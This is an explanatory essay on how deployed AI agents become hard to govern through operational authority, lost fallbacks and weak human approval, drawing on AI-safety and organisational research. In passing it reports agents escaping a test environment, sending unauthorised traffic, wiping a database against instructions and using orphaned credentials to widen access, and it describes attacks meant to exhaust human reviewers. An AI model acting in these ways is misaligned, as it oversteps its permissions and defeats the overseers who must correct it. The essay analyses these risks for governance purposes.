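# When deployed AI systems become hard to govern: operational authority, dependence and the enforcement of oversight

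## What it means for an AI system to resist governance

The governance of an AI system consists of the rules, decisions and powers through which developers, deploying organisations, courts and governments direct, restrict or stop it. Governing most software is routine because whoever runs a program can usually change it or stop using it. According to one argument in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, people can lose this power gradually, even if the system has no goals of its own. Organisations give the system accounts and duties, rearrange their work around it, and find years later that the rules for stopping it still exist but are too expensive or too slow to use.

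A manufacturer that pays several hundred suppliers might install an AI agent to help process invoices. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages, changing files or running code, as well as answering questions. At first, the agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and drafts a payment, and a clerk checks the draft and sends the money. Two years later, the agent sends the money itself, and the clerk sees only unusual cases.

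The manufacturer is invented, but companies already sell products for each stage. The agent in Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* only produces drafts. It watches a mailbox for invoices, extracts the amounts and suggests accounts, and a person must approve the result before it enters the books. Coupa (2026), which sells purchasing software, has an agent that does more. In five weeks it assembled 14 payment batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. A person or a separate system still has to release the money, as PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* points out. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* describes an agent that takes payment requests from documents and emails and initiates the payments.

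The agent's access changes when it moves from drafting to paying. To enter the bank's portal, it needs a credential, which is a password, key, token or certificate that lets a person or program into a system. Once inside, it needs a permission, which is an authorisation to perform a given kind of action. If an administrator removes the permission to pay but leaves the credential valid, the agent goes back to reading and drafting. The US standards institute NIST also distinguishes between the two. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask separately how a firm should authenticate an agent (verify which agent it is) and how it should authorise one (decide what it may do).

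Operational authority is what a deployed system can in practice decide or do without anyone else acting first. The paying agent has much more of it than the drafting agent, even if the same model runs both. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer services, distinguishes authority from capability. An agent with read-only access becomes more capable when it learns to choose its own diagnostic queries, but it still can't change anything. A crude controller with no general diagnostic ability can have authority to make one pre-approved repair. The definition includes "in practice" because formal authority, the recognised right to decide, can differ from real authority, the effective control over the decision. A clerk who approves every draft unread keeps formal authority but probably no longer has real authority.

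### Who can act on the agent

The developer of the underlying model can retrain it to correct a fault, limit what it will do for any customer, or stop offering it. The manufacturer, as the deploying organisation, has more direct control over the agent. It can lower the payment limit, narrow the permissions, or suspend or replace the agent. Microsoft's customers, for example, can stop a task midway, and their administrators can disable the agent for a whole company at any time. A regulator sets rules for a class of systems and, where the law allows, orders a firm to restrict or withdraw one. A court decides disputes brought before it, and may order a party to stop using the agent or to pay for the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science, also includes cloud providers and model-hosting platforms among those who manage risk, and notes that these actors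 share little information with one another.

Regulators and courts normally act on people and companies, who must then act on the agent. DeBardeleben (2026) similarly observes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that liability gives an organisation reason to be careful, but affects the model only through the organisation's choices about deployment. If a court orders the manufacturer to stop paying a certain supplier, the order takes effect when somebody at the manufacturer changes a setting, so it matters a good deal whether anyone there still knows which setting to change.

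These parties exercise control and oversight, which policy documents often conflate. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define control as measures that operate before or during a system's action to prevent failure. For the payments agent, this could be a cap on amounts, a block on unknown bank accounts, or a person who must approve each transfer. Oversight, in their usage, either concerns policy and governance or comes after the event. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one, as a monthly audit of payments does.

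Some oversight is meant to prevent harm, such as an alarm that sounds when a supplier's bank details change. Manheim and Homewood argue that all such preventive oversight depends on control. The alarm, for instance, is useless unless the person who hears it can hold the payment. Later review may be enough where an error is easy to undo, and they mention fraudulent transactions that banks catch in time to reverse. They also concede that the distinction between oversight and control depends partly on how one describes the system. A production line with a human inspector at the end can be described as a machine under oversight, or as one larger system with control built in. The distinction still matters for the manufacturer, because it could lose the practical means to stop its agent while keeping complete oversight of it, with every payment in a log that auditors read.

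### Three senses of "resistance"

People who say an AI system resists governance may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An AI system resists governance when the system itself acts against correction. For example, a manufacturer withdraws an agent's permission to make payments, and the agent finds another account and keeps paying. The technical literature calls the opposite quality corrigibility, an agent's disposition to cooperate with people who correct it. The term describes conduct, so applying it doesn't require settling whether the machine has desires. The possibility of resistance is not purely theoretical. DeBardeleben recounts how an agent in an OpenAI evaluation broke out of its test environment in July 2026, though it was pursuing its assigned task and showed no sign of wanting to be free.

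Resistance by people means that those who rely on the system oppose or delay a restriction. The finance director asks for an exemption until the year's accounts close, and suppliers used to being paid within a day complain. These objections are not improper, and the objectors may be right. Argument before a decision is part of governance, but opposition counts as resistance here once those in charge have decided and it keeps their decision from taking effect.

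Resistance by cost can occur even when nobody objects to removing a system. Everyone at the manufacturer agrees that the agent should go, but the clerks who used to pay suppliers have left, and no one remembers the discount terms that the agent applies. The company is in a state of dependence, meaning that it cannot do the task acceptably once the system is withdrawn. It has no fallback, meaning no people or other software ready to do the task instead. The withdrawal cost is everything the company would lose by restricting or removing the agent, including losses from disruption, rebuilding and retraining. Lock-in occurs when that cost keeps a system in place although those in charge would otherwise remove or restrict it.

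The "although" clause is needed because any useful tool is costly to give up, and a company that would choose the same agent again is not locked in. The clause also leaves room for disagreement, because a cost that the manufacturer finds unacceptable may seem tolerable to a court or to a supplier whom the agent has failed to pay.

Resistance by people and resistance by cost can both occur without any intention in the machine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that dangerous outcomes do not require consciousness or hostility. They argue just as firmly that delegation alone does not permanently remove human power, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that has handed over all its payments but keeps two trained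 clerks and a tested manual procedure has delegated a great deal without meeting resistance.

These three senses do not correspond neatly to the more familiar term "loss of control", which here means a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It treats the difference between those last two conditions as critical. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports a scale from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which runs from "deviation" (harm short of national consequences) through "bounded" loss of control (severe damage that is hard but possible to contain) to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. Lock-in at a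 single manufacturer would barely count on that scale, but it would be more serious if thousands of firms, or a ministry, were locked in.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a division that comes closer. In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions until those decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to intervene effectively. The review covers 19 empirical studies, all chosen for their bearing on the active kind, and excludes the passive kind. Resistance from people or from cost would usually count as passive, but the match is imperfect because an organization can become dependent on a system it understands. The manufacturer might understand every payment its agent makes and still be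 unable to do without the agent.

### Four hard cases

A popular chatbot that millions use for advice and drafting, but that has no access to anybody's accounts, has almost no operational authority, because it only gives answers and the user does the acting. A ban would anger many people, and they might resist it, but the chatbot's popularity does not show that they would succeed. One episode suggests they might not. DeBardeleben relates that the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models from the developer Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can evidently cut off every user at once. However, the suspension was too brief to show much about the pressure that a year without the models would have produced.

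An old payroll program may be the purest example of resistance by cost, even though it contains no AI. The programmers who wrote it have retired, nobody dares to change it, and the staff rely on it to be paid. It even has some operational authority, since it works out and issues the wages each month without anyone acting first. I think the definition should include this program, because lock-in is an old problem with software, and what organisations have learnt from earlier systems is therefore relevant to AI. An AI agent could make lock-in broader. The payroll program does one job by fixed rules, whereas a single agent can take over many jobs that call for judgement, including those of the people who would otherwise have been the fallback.

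Suppose an IT department gives an agent administrator rights over its servers for a trial and then forgets about it. The agent has great operational authority because it can delete data and create accounts, but nobody relies on it. Removing it would take a few minutes and no one would complain, so there would be no resistance from people or from cost. The system itself could still resist, and its administrator rights would make that resistance worse. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity checks for agents, warns that an agent pursuing a task may come across orphaned credentials and use them to widen its access. This agent is therefore dangerous but not yet hard to govern. Conversely, a company may depend completely on an agent that can only write drafts.

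The freely downloadable model is the most awkward of the four. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers that fix how the model behaves, and anyone can run a copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading irreversibly and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Manheim and Homewood note that the developer will generally have no oversight of chatbots that others deploy from such a release. For a regulator who wants the model withdrawn everywhere, this is the extreme case of resistance by cost, because no amount of money would be enough. The obstacle is the number of copies and the fact that no one knows where they all are, not dependence on the model. A firm that runs one copy can delete it, so whether the model resists governance depends on who is trying to govern it and what they are trying to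 achieve.

### Control as the ability to set and achieve goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, base their whole account on that kind of relativity. They complain that most writers on the subject discuss losing control without first saying what control is. Under their own definition, which does not mention commanding a machine, a person or group is in control if it can choose goals that are realistically within its reach and then reliably attain them, provided that success was "not a foregone conclusion". This condition excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising.

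They list four things that a person or organisation needs to be in control. It must be able to set its goals and reset them when circumstances change. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs its plans, which they call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. And the goals of its parts must agree well enough with those of the whole.

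Suppose the manufacturer decides to pay its smallest suppliers first, because several are close to bankruptcy. The agent is not set up to pay in that order, the vendor quotes six months for the change, and no clerk is left who could do the work by hand. The agent has not disobeyed anyone and still pays every invoice correctly, but the company has lost the ability to reset one of the agent's goals and to intervene. Chin and colleagues mention a similar failure, in which organisations cut their workforce on the false assumption that AI can replace it.

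This is why they hold that people can lose control through AI behaviour "far below the level of superintelligence", the level at which systems outperform humans at nearly everything. They add that humans can lose control without the AI gaining any. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence lose some of their ability to judge cases, even though no AI has replaced the judges.

The definition is very wide, and the paper acknowledges that losses of control in this sense "have existed for a long time". It covers both the payroll program and a heating system in a blizzard. The argument therefore establishes that AI can cause a loss of control without superintelligence, but leaves open how often this happens and how serious it is. Asking who is in control and at what level, as the paper insists on doing, helps answer this. The manufacturer cannot change the order of payments this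 month, but it can still pay for the six months of work, hire clerks or move to another vendor. As long as it can afford one of these, it has lost control of a procedure but not of the business.

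## The argument that practical power accumulates, and where it came from

A manufacturer that cannot change the order in which its AI agent pays suppliers has lost control of one procedure. The worry is that such losses build on one another through decisions that look sensible at the time. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Because an AI system is useful, an organisation gives it more credentials, permissions and duties.
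2. As the system goes on performing well, people check its work less.
3. The organisation loses its other ways of doing the work, because staff leave, skills fade and older software falls out of use.
4. The withdrawal cost comes to exceed what those in charge are willing to pay.
5. All of this happens before anyone has clear evidence that the system is dangerous.

Conclusion: when the evidence arrives, the rules for restricting the system still exist, but those in charge find them hard to enforce.

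Practical power can accumulate even when nobody is careless and each decision would probably pass a review. A manager at the manufacturer raises the agent's payment limit after six months without an error. The clerk who checks the payments starts to sample one in fifty, finds nothing wrong and moves to another job, and the company sees no reason to hire a replacement. An auditor then discovers that the agent has been paying a fraudulent supplier, but returning to manual payment would take four months.

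### Machines too fast to correct and too useful to remove

The parts of the argument come from writers who worked decades apart, most of whom cared about only one or two of the steps. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that a man-made machine is "at any time open to human interference". He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that a machine that works faster than its operators may finish its task long before they understand what it did. By then their criticism is useless, so they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

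He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but send back no information about the position of the limbs, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, a company can have an off switch that works perfectly and still lack control, because nobody learns in time that they should press it.

Wiener's examples are weaker than his reasoning. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and concluded that they had escaped the programmer's full control, but a programmer who loses a game can still turn the program off. His imaginary bottle factory is more convincing. It runs at maximum output until unsold bottles bankrupt the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He would have willingly shut the factory had he known. Wiener therefore supports the premise about timing (5)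 but says almost nothing about the premise about cost (4).

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, discussed how computers become hard to remove in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage Nicholas Carr quotes in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once people have integrated it so thoroughly that it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this was "virtually a tautology", but thought it worth stating because it reminds people that bringing computers into a complex activity may be an irreversible commitment. He also noted that modern society had not needed the computer to survive, which implies that the dependence came later, from the way people built around it.

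The admission matters because a tautology can't show how often integration goes that far. Kevin Kelly raised another difficulty on his blog, The Technium, where he replaced "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage and suggested that everything in it might be said of printing too. The comparison doesn't refute Weizenbaum's mechanism, but it makes it somewhat less alarming, because people can evidently govern the uses of a technology they could never remove. No modern society could give up printing, yet courts can still punish libel and publishers can still withdraw books.

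The fear was already old by then. Wiener had cited Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who predicted that machines might take control of mankind, and Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined "technics-out-of-control" as a theme in political thought.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is expensive, difficult and slow. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of the car, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the dilemma as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. A technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social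 and economic life, and those same steps make it hard to alter.

The dilemma has a logical gap between its early and late stages, because there may be a period when the harm is already visible and change is still easy. For a payments agent, that period might be a three-month trial. Even in the late stage, "expensive, difficult and slow" does not mean impossible. Collingridge would hardly have objected to either point, since he aimed to increase society's power over technology. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his work in depth.

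### Four versions from 2025 and 2026

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, devised the scale that runs from deviation through bounded to strict loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. All 12 exceeded a threshold of about $1.4 billion, which the team adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Eight were bounded and four ended in human extinction. Stix and colleagues therefore do not count deviation as loss of control. They class the case of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against instructions as a deviation.

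Stix and colleagues' graph has one axis for severity and another for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. For lack of better data, they used the same economic estimate for both. The graph therefore can't show a harm that is mild but very hard to stop, such as lock-in at an ordinary company. They list cases where severity and persistence differ as a subject for future research.

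For now, they recommend considering three things outside the model. The deployment context is a system's use and setting, so transcribing old documents for an army is a different context from choosing its targets. Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions limit what the system may do with those affordances. They advise granting only what the task requires.

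However, they do not expect this restraint to last. As systems improve, the gains from giving them wider access grow, and so does the pressure from competitors who have already done so. Society then reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could obtain by itself, enough capability and access to cause loss of control once a catalyst sets it off. People may bring about this state by granting the access, or the system may get round its limits. The catalyst for loss of control could then be misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction.

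Stix and colleagues think that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control. Unless the probability of a catalyst is zero, they write, "every deployment is a roll of the dice". That conclusion assumes the probability doesn't fall too quickly. If the chance of a catalyst stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one within fifty years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If the annual chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having one stays below 2%. Stix and colleagues accept that safeguards might prevent loss of control indefinitely, so the disagreement is about whether safeguards can improve faster than access widens.

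*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a catalyst, even if every AI system worked as its makers intended. These institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI replaces most workers, wages will no longer support that spending, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to care what its citizens want.

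Competition drives the process. A firm that keeps strict human oversight falls behind one that does not, and managers who resist this pressure are replaced by those who give in. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill, and firms stop teaching it, because they expect AI to take over the work. This is a stronger form of the premise about lost alternatives (3), since the human alternative begins to disappear before AI can do the job. They answer the objection that people would notice and coordinate by arguing that each institution weakens the others. For instance, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on changing policy and public opinion.

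The argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people mainly because institutions need people. This is hard to refute or establish from history because, as Kulveit and colleagues remark, nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human work. Such scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. The method divides any operation into a controller, the process under control, the means of acting on that process and the sensors that report back. The paper examines how each part could fail when the process contains AI. In one scenario, the people in charge see that they should take the system offline and everything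 else works, but they lack the will to do it.

The reasons may be economic (the system earns money), operational (a vital service would stop), political (powerful investors object) or psychological (executives who staked their reputations on the project find it hard to admit that it has gone wrong). The psychological reason complicates the premise about cost (4), because an executive may refuse to accept a loss that the organisation would hardly feel. In another scenario, people relax a safeguard after a period without accidents because they take this as proof that they never needed it, when they may only have been lucky.

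Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist of possible failures but do not measure how often any of them happens. Their worked example, an intelligence agency whose agent monitors chats for bomb threats, is hypothetical. They also mostly leave out the people above the controller, such as senior managers and regulators, who could overrule a controller who is unwilling to act.

In the most recent version of the argument, *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations in which nobody is in a position to refuse give control away "one delegation at a time". They distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control. An organisation has institutional control if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide on a stop, and are held accountable if they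 fail to. For example, a manufacturer with a working off switch but nobody responsible for pressing it has only technical control.

Agents make this worse. "The agent stores the instruction, not the purpose", they write, and it keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. They cite, as rough evidence, a 2026 survey for a vendor of control tools in which 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved. They propose that every agent should have a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. An agent with an expiry date stops unless somebody renews it, instead of running until somebody stops it. This would deal well with forgotten agents, but it would do much less for a company whose clerks have gone, because the owner would simply renew the agent.

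Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues because they trace the loss to decisions that a named person could have made differently. The two papers are closer to agreement on competition, where Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that each leading AI laboratory can slow its own work but not the work of the others.

### Which premises carry the weight

Let W be the withdrawal cost, and let D be the damage that those in charge expect if they leave the system as it is. If they weigh only these two things, they will act when D exceeds W. According to the argument, W rises before D becomes visible.

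Suppose that removing the payments agent would cost the manufacturer $20,000 in the agent's third month and $2 million after two years. In the third month, the company would remove the agent over a fault that might cost $100,000. After two years, it would still act on a fault that might cost $5 million, but it would tolerate the $100,000 fault because removing the agent would cost more, so it has lost the power to correct faults of moderate size.

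Lost alternatives (3) are the main source of W. Wider access (1) chiefly affects D, because an agent that can send money can do more damage than one that only drafts payments, but a company can become dependent on either. Reduced checking (2) delays the discovery of D. It is not strictly necessary, since a company that inspects every payment can still find itself unable to do without the agent. Timing (5) matters most, because if the danger becomes visible while W is still $20,000, the manufacturer removes the agent.

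Timing is also the hardest premise to establish in general, because it compares two timelines that vary from case to case. A fault may show up in a test before anyone installs the system, or a failure at one firm may warn all the others. The danger may also be clear to some people but not to others. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention that in May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised traffic from agents under evaluation, but that the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

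Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, offer a formula for how W might grow. Work goes to whichever person or machine has the highest utility, U = q/c + ηm, where q is the quality of the work, c is its cost, m is how well the rest of the organisation already fits around that way of working, and η is the importance of that fit. They assume that m rises with use. For example, an installed agent with q/c = 1 and m = 1 might face a better rival with q/c = 1.3 and m = 0. If η is 0.5, the installed agent scores 1.5 against the rival's 1.3 and keeps the work, but if η is zero, the rival takes over at once.

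The formula shows little beyond where lock-in would have to come from. Shu and Wei prove that work concentrates in one place, but they do so by assuming that use improves fit and that fit attracts more use. They report no measurement of η in any organisation. A manager who insists on giving a tenth of the invoices to clerks breaks the assumption, because the work no longer all goes wherever U is highest.

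### One agent, or AI in general

The premises look stronger together than they are, because "the system" can change its meaning between them.

| What "the system" means | What withdrawal involves | What could take its place |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment, such as the manufacturer's payments agent | An administrator disables it or removes its permissions | Clerks, or another agent |
| One model that runs in many deployments | The developer stops offering it, or each customer switches | Another model that works with the same tools |
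| One supplier, with its models, software and contracts | Customers move their data and procedures elsewhere | Another supplier |
| AI in general | Firms and governments stop automating the work | People, if enough of them still have the skills |

Once the manufacturer's last clerk leaves, the company needs an AI system to pay its suppliers, but not necessarily the one it has. If a rival agent is ready for use, withdrawing the present one may be easy. The premise about lost alternatives then applies to AI in general but not to this deployment, so the company's inability to go back to clerks doesn't show that it can't remove this agent.

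The literature makes a similar shift from individual systems to society. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the longer study, describes society as entering a state of vulnerability, which takes "at least one" highly advanced system to create. That description might be justified if the one system had access to a power grid, but not if it only had access to a mailbox. By contrast, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. An administrator would then have no particular system to switch off, and much of the remedy would be to manage how society adopts AI and make sure that people's needs are met.

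Evidence about one meaning is therefore of little use in judging another. A company that replaces its agent over a weekend has shown that the deployment was easy to govern, but this does not rebut Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the replacement was also an AI system and the clerks are still gone. Their argument could also be right about the economy as a whole even if every agent in it remained easy to remove. Extending the argument from one firm to society requires a further premise, for example that competition pushes most firms the same way at once, or that thousands of them rely on the same model.

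Even with the meaning fixed, "hard to enforce" is a matter of degree. The manufacturer has options besides keeping or removing the agent. It could lower the payment limit this afternoon at almost no cost, require a person to approve new bank accounts by next week, and change suppliers within the year. These measures differ in their withdrawal cost and in how much harm they would prevent.

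## Who decides when a person only approves

If the manufacturer requires a clerk to approve every payment, the clerk has formal authority over the payments agent. Whether the clerk also has real authority depends on what the clerk knows when approving a payment. Economists studied this problem in the 1990s for proposals made by human subordinates.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss who can choose one of several projects or none, and a subordinate who investigates them and recommends one. They call the subordinate "the agent", but this section uses that word for AI agents. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. The projects look identical until someone investigates them, and at least one is so bad that nobody would want to choose one blindly.

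The boss's investigation succeeds with probability E, and she then knows what every project would yield. The subordinate's investigation succeeds with probability e. An informed boss picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the project that suits him best and she accepts it. If neither is informed, he recommends doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that only he is informed.

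Suppose the manufacturer's agent sends one clerk 400 payment requests a day. Properly checking an invoice against the order, the contract and the delivery note takes five minutes. The clerk can do 96 such checks in a 480-minute shift, so E is 96/400, or 0.24. If the agent works out what to pay in 95% of cases, e is 0.95 and (1 − 0.24) × 0.95 = 0.722. The agent therefore decides about 72% of the requests, although the clerk signs all of them.

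To check everything, the company would need 2,000 minutes a day, or more than four clerks. If business doubles and the company still employs one clerk, E falls to 0.12 and the agent's share rises to about 84%. The agent's operational authority grows even though nobody has changed its permissions or the approval rule.

### Why an uninformed boss says yes

The boss in the model is neither lazy nor deceived. Let B be her gain from the project she likes best. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead, she gains αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. An uninformed boss who rejects the proposal gains nothing, so she does better to accept it. Her expected payoff is

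EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is what her own investigating costs her. Becoming informed about a decision raises her payoff, before that cost, by (1 − αe)B.

Suppose the right decision on a typical request is worth $10 to the manufacturer and a five-minute check costs $2.50 in wages. If α is 0.98, a check is worth (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) × $10, or about $0.69, so the clerk should sign without checking. If α is 0.6, a check is worth $4.30, so the clerk should check. With $1,000 at stake, a check is worth $69 even when α is 0.98, so a clerk who is right to sign small invoices without checking should still check large ones.

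A clerk who seldom checks may not find out that α is lower than everyone believes. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, one arrives about every 25 working days. A clerk who checks a random 24% of requests will approve roughly three-quarters of the frauds.

The model also assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is never worse for the boss than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that her formal authority becomes entirely ineffective only under this assumption. If a proposed project could cause her a loss, she can refuse to sign until the subordinate shows her evidence that it won't. Similarly, a clerk with no time to study an invoice can still reject any payment without proof of who owns the bank account.

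Part of the model fits AI agents badly. A human subordinate investigates less when his boss often overrules him, because his effort is more likely to be wasted. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firms always overload their managers somewhat, so that subordinates have a reason to show initiative. A payments agent works just as thoroughly when a clerk often overrules it, so the manufacturer gains no extra effort by leaving it alone.

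The human subordinate also admits when he knows nothing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong. An agent that guessed whenever it was uninformed would settle 76% of the requests, and some payments would be approved without anyone being informed about them.

### What reviewers catch

In the worked example, every check succeeds. Research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, suggests that this is optimistic. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green's survey of 41 such policies, draws on this research.

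Green found that people are generally unable to do the supervising that oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms because an agency can point to the human who signs. He proposed that, before the public reviews a plan, agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human check works. His evidence predates AI agents, but reviewers still face time pressure. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he describes people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts as having a tight schedule and many cases.

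The best recent numbers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, which by default used to ask its user to approve each action. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe to approve. Aghion and Tirole warned of a similar problem with counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, who may hold back proposals they expect their bosses to reject.

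A test with dangerous commands avoids this difficulty, because the right answer is always to refuse. Hyrax, a website for software developers, reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, caught 89% of the same commands, and its catch rate did not fall during a session.

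In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, and it reports that business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more code changes. But a gap between 14% and 89% is too wide to dismiss on those grounds. If the result holds in ordinary use, users who stop approving each command lose formal authority but gain protection. Real authority over which commands run then lies largely with the classifier, which Anthropic built and can alter.

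The quality of the prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. These fall into two overlapping groups: in 80 cases the user had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the study collected only failures, it can't show how often approval works.

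More approval requests can therefore mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. The reviewer reads all five but clicks through the five hundred, including a malicious one near the end. An attacker could cause this deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

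### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions one by one, but they interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

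The researchers read this as a change of method, from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. Aghion and Tirole called such an arrangement among people "contingent delegation". The subordinate starts work without permission. The boss may halt it later, but halting it causes some loss, so she does so only to avoid a greater one. This can be a sensible way to supervise a programmer, whose mistakes are often easy to undo before anyone uses the program.

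The Decoder, an AI news site, played down the increase, writing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Claude, which classified the data, attributed 32% of interruptions to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users having received enough help to continue on their own. Many interruptions therefore had little to do with catching a dangerous action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention regardless of how closely anyone is watching.

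Monitoring works only while someone is paying attention. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to sit through, but the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In the user study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often did something else while their agent worked. They adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, their time and their confidence in the AI, but some kept prompting and approving while checking only whether the final result worked. *Looks Fine to Me* therefore warns against treating the amount of interaction as evidence of effective oversight.

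Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where step-by-step approval is least practical. The researchers treat these estimates as upper bounds because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. They also acknowledge that customers may review work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The figures cover one company's models, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so they are weak evidence about payments.

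### Influence over the options

Suppose the manufacturer hires enough clerks to check every request. For each invoice, the agent lets them choose between paying today with a 2% discount and paying in full next month. The clerks verify the amounts and always choose correctly between the two options. But the goods on one invoice arrived damaged, and the best course is to dispute it. The clerks don't get to make that choice because the agent determines their options and never offered a dispute.

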